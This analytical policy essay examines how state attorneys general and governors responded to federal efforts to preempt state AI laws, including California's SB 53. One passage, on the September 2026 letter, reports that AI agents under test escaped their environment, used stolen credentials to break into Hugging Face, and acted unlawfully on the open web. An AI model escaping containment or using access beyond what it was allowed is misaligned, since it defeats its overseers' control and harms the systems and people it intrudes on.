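California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote his own letter on November 21, 2025, four days before the joint letter, which he also signed. His first example of a state AI law was California's new transparency and reporting rules for frontier models, and he mentioned deepfakes and chatbots after that (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He asked that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. Since only his office can sue for penalties under SB 53, he was partly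 defending his own powers.

Bonta also argued that state rules had not held back the industry. Like Newsom, he cited the 32 leading AI companies based in California. His other example, the state's privacy law, is better evidence because California's AI industry grew enormously after the law took effect in 2020.

Colorado did not sign the joint letter, but its attorney general, Phil Weiser, supported it in a separate letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. He opposed a moratorium without federal rules, but he thought it appropriate for federal law to preempt state regulation if Congress passed a "robust and protective" framework that state attorneys general could enforce. He had said the same about data privacy in 2019. He also agreed with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and gave Colorado's own law as an example of an unnecessary cost because of the burdens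 it put on companies that use AI in hiring.

A bill like the FRONTIER Act would divide Weiser and Bonta. It lets state attorneys general opt in to enforcement, so Weiser could support it if he thought the federal rules were strong enough. Bonta would have to oppose it because it stops California from going further. Newsom and Wiener differ in a similar way. The split between Weiser and Bonta did not show in the joint letters because in 2025 Congress was offering no federal rules to disagree about.

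### Did the letters defeat the moratorium?

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium after state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties "rallied against the measure", according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025), which carried the same Reuters story. The letters probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. The attorneys general's May letter was not enough by itself, since the House passed the bill after they sent it.

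The moratorium faced other obstacles. It fit poorly with the Senate's budget rules, and tying it to broadband money gave states a financial reason to object. Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to oppose it. On the day of the legislators' letter, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, announced that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and that she would have voted no if she had known. The bill had passed by a single vote, so a no vote from her could have defeated it.

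The best evidence that the letters had influence is Marsha Blackburn's withdrawal from her deal with Cruz, which ended the moratorium's chances. She and the attorneys general both worried about how the moratorium would affect state laws on children's safety. They may have influenced her, but she had her own record on the subject and other people were lobbying her too. The final vote margin is weak evidence of the letters' influence, because the provision was already doomed and even Cruz voted to strike it.

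### Comments to the FCC

In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on whether it had the power to preempt state AI laws. On December 18, Bonta and about two dozen other attorneys general, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, told the commission that it did not.

The FCC's power comes from Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state and local policies that effectively prevent companies from building telecommunications networks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, the attorneys general replied that the agency had never claimed the section covered "state oversight of decisions made by software". They argued that if it did, the FCC could regulate the whole economy, including self-driving cars and the practice of law.

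The argument looks strong, particularly after *West Virginia v. EPA*. It applies to SB 53 as much as to any consumer law, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from building a telecommunications network.

### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado was the first state to face the Justice Department in court over AI regulation. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 205, required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) describes as biased results that disadvantage people because of traits such as race. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

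Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on April 9, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department alleged that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, but did not argue preemption. It said the law violated that guarantee both by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect racial groups or the sexes and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

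Weiser now had to defend a law he had criticized. He agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department stepped in. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) counts the case as the AI Litigation Task Force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later. But in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) describe an agreed pause while xAI's motion was pending. In May, before any judge had decided whether the law was constitutional, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one.

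The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it was not the only reason for the change. Weiser had been calling for a revision since at least September 2025, before Trump signed the executive order. The administration got rid of a law it disliked without gaining a precedent it could use elsewhere.

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53. The argument it made in Colorado would be of little use against SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination between groups. The department would need other arguments, such as ones based on the First Amendment or the dormant Commerce Clause.

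### The September 2026 appeal

On September 24, 2026, a new group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) names 24 states, one more than in its headline, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The total matches the 26 signers in the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

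This time frontier AI was the main subject. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attorneys general wrote that Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged that their own agents had also reached the open web and acted dangerously and unlawfully. They blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching its goal and so can teach it to take reckless shortcuts. Nick Brown of Washington warned of "potentially existential risks", as KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026) reported.

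They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents with public findings, and freedom for company leaders to put safety above profit. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence. SB 53 does much less. The Illinois account mentions no injuries at Hugging Face, so the breach may not have met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Even if it had, the report would have been confidential.

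The attorneys general's letter asked for federal rules but also demanded that Congress not preempt state law and that it give state officials full authority to enforce the federal rules. Bonta took the same position in November 2025. Colorado signed too, although Weiser had been willing to accept preemption under a good federal law. He may have changed his mind, or accepted a clause he disliked in a letter he otherwise supported.

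Oklahoma's attorney general was the only Republican to sign the September letter, and none of the 11 Republicans who signed the November 2025 letter did. Those 11 may still have opposed preemption and refused for other reasons, since the September letter asked for far more federal regulation than the earlier one and for an international effort to control the pace of AI. Party politics may also have played a part, with elections six weeks away. Republicans were still signing joint letters about technology. On November 4, NAAG announced that 45 state and territory attorneys general had pressed Congress to protect children online, a number that required many Republicans.

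## Why Republican governors objected

On June 27, 2025, four days before the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to take it out. They supported Trump and nearly everything else in the bill, but they did not want to lose AI laws that their own states had passed. Those laws dealt with matters like deepfakes and chatbots, and none that the governors named resembled SB 53.

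### The letter of June 2025

Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the letter to the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. The Republican governors (2025) called the budget bill "a win for the American people" and endorsed the president's "vision of American AI dominance". They asked the two leaders only to remove the "one small portion" that threatened the states' work on AI.

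The governors named only a few kinds of law. Arkansas had set basic copyright rules for generative AI, protected people from the use of their likeness without consent, and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children. Utah required that people be told when they were interacting with an AI, and had other consumer protections. *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, lists three Arkansas acts on these subjects, all of which Sanders had signed that year.

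The governors also objected on principle. They wrote that Congress was taking away every state's right to regulate AI "without a thoughtful public debate" and that states should be free to act as "laboratories of democracy". They accepted that the United States was competing with China over AI but refused to sacrifice their residents' health and safety to win.

Sanders argued against waiting for federal rules in *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, a Washington Post op-ed. She wrote that Congress had moved at a "glacial" pace to protect children from social media, and she expected industry lobbying to paralyze it again. She also warned that Arkansas would be unable to ban AI child pornography for a decade, which was probably wrong because the House had exempted state laws with criminal penalties. Her likeness and copyright examples were better, because people usually enforce such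 rights through civil lawsuits. The letter's claim that the provision would "prohibit" state protections was also overstated, since the Senate's version tied the moratorium to broadband money that a state could refuse.

Ten of the 27 Republican governors did not sign, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, Greg Abbott of Texas and Mike Braun of Indiana. DeSantis was publicly attacking preemption by November, and Braun later helped lead the governors' joint work on AI, so the list of signatures does not show that a governor who did not sign wanted the moratorium.

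Sanders called the Senate vote "a monumental win for state leaders" and thanked Marsha Blackburn, according to the Arkansas Governor's Office. When Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the defense bill that November, Sanders told them to "drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities", according to Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025). DeSantis called the attempt "an insult to voters". He had also objected to Congress blocking state rules without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own, Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported.

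### DeSantis's answer to the executive order

DeSantis gave his legal argument on December 15, 2025, four days after Trump signed the order against state AI laws. Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* and Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order* quote him at length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Congress can preempt state law on certain issues under Article I of the Constitution, which sets out its powers.
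2. A president cannot do the same by executive order.
3. Florida's proposals fall largely within what Trump's order leaves to the states.
4. If the federal government sued anyway, Florida would be "well positioned to prevail".

DeSantis was right that an executive order can't preempt state law. His claim that the order spared Florida's plans was weaker, because its exemptions apply only to the preemption bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft. The exemptions also cover only part of what DeSantis proposed. Parental controls fall under child safety, and a ban on Chinese AI tools in state agencies falls under state purchasing, but limits on AI therapy and on insurers' use of AI are not exempt.

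DeSantis doubted that the dormant Commerce Clause would help the federal government much in a lawsuit, and said Florida was acting within its Tenth Amendment rights. That amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. It would not protect a Florida law from a valid act of Congress, as DeSantis's own point about Article I implies. A free speech claim might have been a bigger threat, because Florida wanted to restrict minors' conversations with chatbots.

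DeSantis did not expect the administration to sue Florida. MEAWW's *Ron DeSantis insists Florida can advance AI policies alongside federal oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that federal officials were "worried about California, Colorado, doing really crazy things". He seems to have shared that worry, but he named no particular law, so the remark is not evidence of what he thought of SB 53.

Most of his legal argument also supports California. If Trump's order cannot preempt a Florida chatbot law, it cannot preempt SB 53 either. Only the claim that the administration approves of Florida's proposals is specific to Florida.

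DeSantis's answer to the argument about China is less useful to California. He said that China was "not even competing" to make the AI products that harm American children, so Florida could restrict them without falling behind. That argument works for companion chatbots, but Chinese and American companies do compete over frontier models. A defender of SB 53 has to argue instead that publishing safety documents slows a developer very little.

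### What became of Florida's AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis had announced his "AI Bill of Rights" earlier that month, defying Trump's wish to stop state AI regulation, as the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal* reported. The plan would have let parents read their children's conversations with a chatbot, limit the hours of use and receive alerts about worrying behavior. It would have required companies to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI and to get a person's consent before using their name or image. It would also have banned AI therapy and let local governments reject large data centers.

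None of this concerned catastrophic risk, but the insurance provisions were more intrusive than anything in SB 53. They would have barred insurers from denying a claim solely on an AI's decision and let state regulators inspect the models that insurers used. SB 53 requires documents from developers but gives California no right to inspect their models.

The bill, SB 482, passed the state Senate 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026 and died in the House nine days later without a vote, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2025). It would have required parental consent for minors to use companion chatbots, which imitate emotional relationships. Companies would have had 45 days to fix most violations before facing fines of up to $50,000.

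DeSantis then put AI on the agenda of a special session in April. The Senate passed the refiled bill 37 to 1 on April 28 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). The House speaker, Daniel Perez, a fellow Republican, refused to take it up. His formal reason was that no one had filed a bill before the session began (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

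Perez also objected more broadly that Washington should set AI policy. Caputo (2026) reports in *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* that the Trump administration had also contacted the speaker to discourage the bill. It is hard to say how much that mattered, because Perez's House opposed most of DeSantis's agenda. DeSantis had prepared for a federal lawsuit, but the bill failed in the Florida legislature before anyone could bring one.

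Supporters hoped to revive the bill later in the year. Sam Garrison, the next House speaker, has said that Florida may have to act if the federal government does not, according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*.

### The case for waiting for Congress

Speaker Perez told a television interviewer that Trump's order and the proposed federal legislation did not invite states to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence". He expected Congress to act soon. DeSantis had already said in March that "big tech won't let Congress do anything". So far DeSantis has been closer to right, since Congress has not passed a general AI law.

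Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported a federal pause on state AI laws in 2025 to give Congress time to write national rules. When he signed the state's law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, he attached a statement saying he worried that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and that he would prefer a federal approach.

Unlike the business groups that wanted the moratorium, Polis had signed one of the laws it would have stopped. He had seen Colorado struggle to make broad duties workable. A state that finds its rules too burdensome may also worry that companies will move elsewhere, and a national law would remove that worry. But the moratorium would have removed protections in every state, including those with simpler laws, with no guarantee that Congress would replace them. Colorado addressed the problems with its own law by replacing it in May 2026.

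### Defending state power without SB 53

A governor who defends state AI laws because states should handle local harms can consistently let Congress displace SB 53. Utah's Spencer Cox, a Republican who signed the Sanders letter, came close to this position in February 2026. He said "it's one thing" for a company to develop a model in competition with China, but promised to step in when companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) describes Cox as wanting state authority over certain safety issues while supporting the administration's general approach.

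The Sanders letter defends the right of any state to regulate AI. If states are laboratories of democracy, California should be able to try a law that Arkansas would never pass. A governor who signed the letter and later accepted federal preemption of SB 53 would have to explain why frontier models are different. A reasonable explanation is that California's rules for developers affect people everywhere, whereas Arkansas's likeness law mostly affects Arkansas.

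If Congress exempted child safety and likeness rights but displaced state rules on frontier safety, Arkansas would keep its laws on child abuse material and nonconsensual likenesses, and Florida could still pass parental controls. California would lose most of SB 53. New York and Illinois, which also have Democratic governors, would lose much of their frontier legislation. Every state would lose the power to pass frontier safety laws, but the states in the Sanders letter would keep all the protections the letter named.

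In June 2026, the White House was negotiating to override some state AI laws in return for supporting bills on children's online safety and deepfakes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Blackburn, whose withdrawal from the 2025 compromise helped defeat the moratorium, led the talks. Such a deal would answer most of the Republican governors' specific complaints and leave California with fewer allies.

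Preemption would still take away Republican states' option to pass a frontier AI law. Sanders wrote that AI would change "in ways we can't even begin to predict", which is a good reason for Arkansas to keep that option. Some Republican legislators are interested in such laws. A Utah bill that the White House opposed in early 2026 would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. Other states also already benefit from SB 53. Arkansas officials can read the safety frameworks that it requires developers to publish, which is useful because an AI-assisted attack would be just as dangerous to Arkansas if the developer was in San Francisco.

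Whether the governors' objections apply to preempting SB 53 therefore depends on what Congress replaces it with. Sanders objected to giving up state laws for federal rules that nobody had written, and DeSantis wanted a coherent federal scheme. Both objections would apply if Congress displaced state frontier AI laws without replacing them. If it passed strong federal rules for frontier developers, both governors could accept the loss of SB 53 without contradicting those objections, though Sanders would have to give up the letter's broader claim about state power.

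### The governors' principles of November 2026

By late 2026, governors of both parties were trying to agree on which AI rules the federal government should set. Wes Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor and chair of the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan governors' group on AI on October 1. Trump had just signed a voluntary safety accord with technology executives, and Congress had left for the elections without passing AI legislation. Moore told the Associated Press that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

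The group published its principles on November 22. Moore and Braun led it with Cox and Josh Stein, the Democratic governor of North Carolina. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says the principles should "promote consistency across state frameworks" and help the incoming Congress write a framework "consistent with federalism principles".

Under the principles, the federal government would handle national and international risks from AI development, and states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use AI. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and want developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Federal and state rules should avoid duplicating each other and should not favor large companies over small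 ones.

SB 53 is hard to classify under this scheme. It governs how companies develop frontier models, and the catastrophes it covers could easily be national, so most of it seems to belong on the federal side. California could reply that preventing mass deaths also protects its residents. But if Congress required equivalent safety frameworks and incident reports, the principle against duplication would favor dropping California's versions or accepting the federal ones in their place. SB 53 already allows this substitution for incident reports.

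The whistleblower chapter is easier to defend as a state responsibility because it regulates how employers treat their staff, and Moore named workers among the people governors must protect. On independent reviews, the governors want more than SB 53 provides, and their principles are closer to the FRONTIER Act.

The governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and said they would judge any attempt against the association's existing principles of federalism (Charles, 2026, *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*). They did not endorse that bill or rule out preemption. On the day they published, Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, said Congress could pass AI legislation before the end of the year, without waiting for the new members.

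The governors' division of labor gives residents little protection from national risks until federal rules are in force. The FRONTIER Act could displace SB 53 up to a year before the federal act's own main duties took effect, so a governor who accepted federal control of frontier safety could still reasonably ask Congress to leave California's law in place until then.
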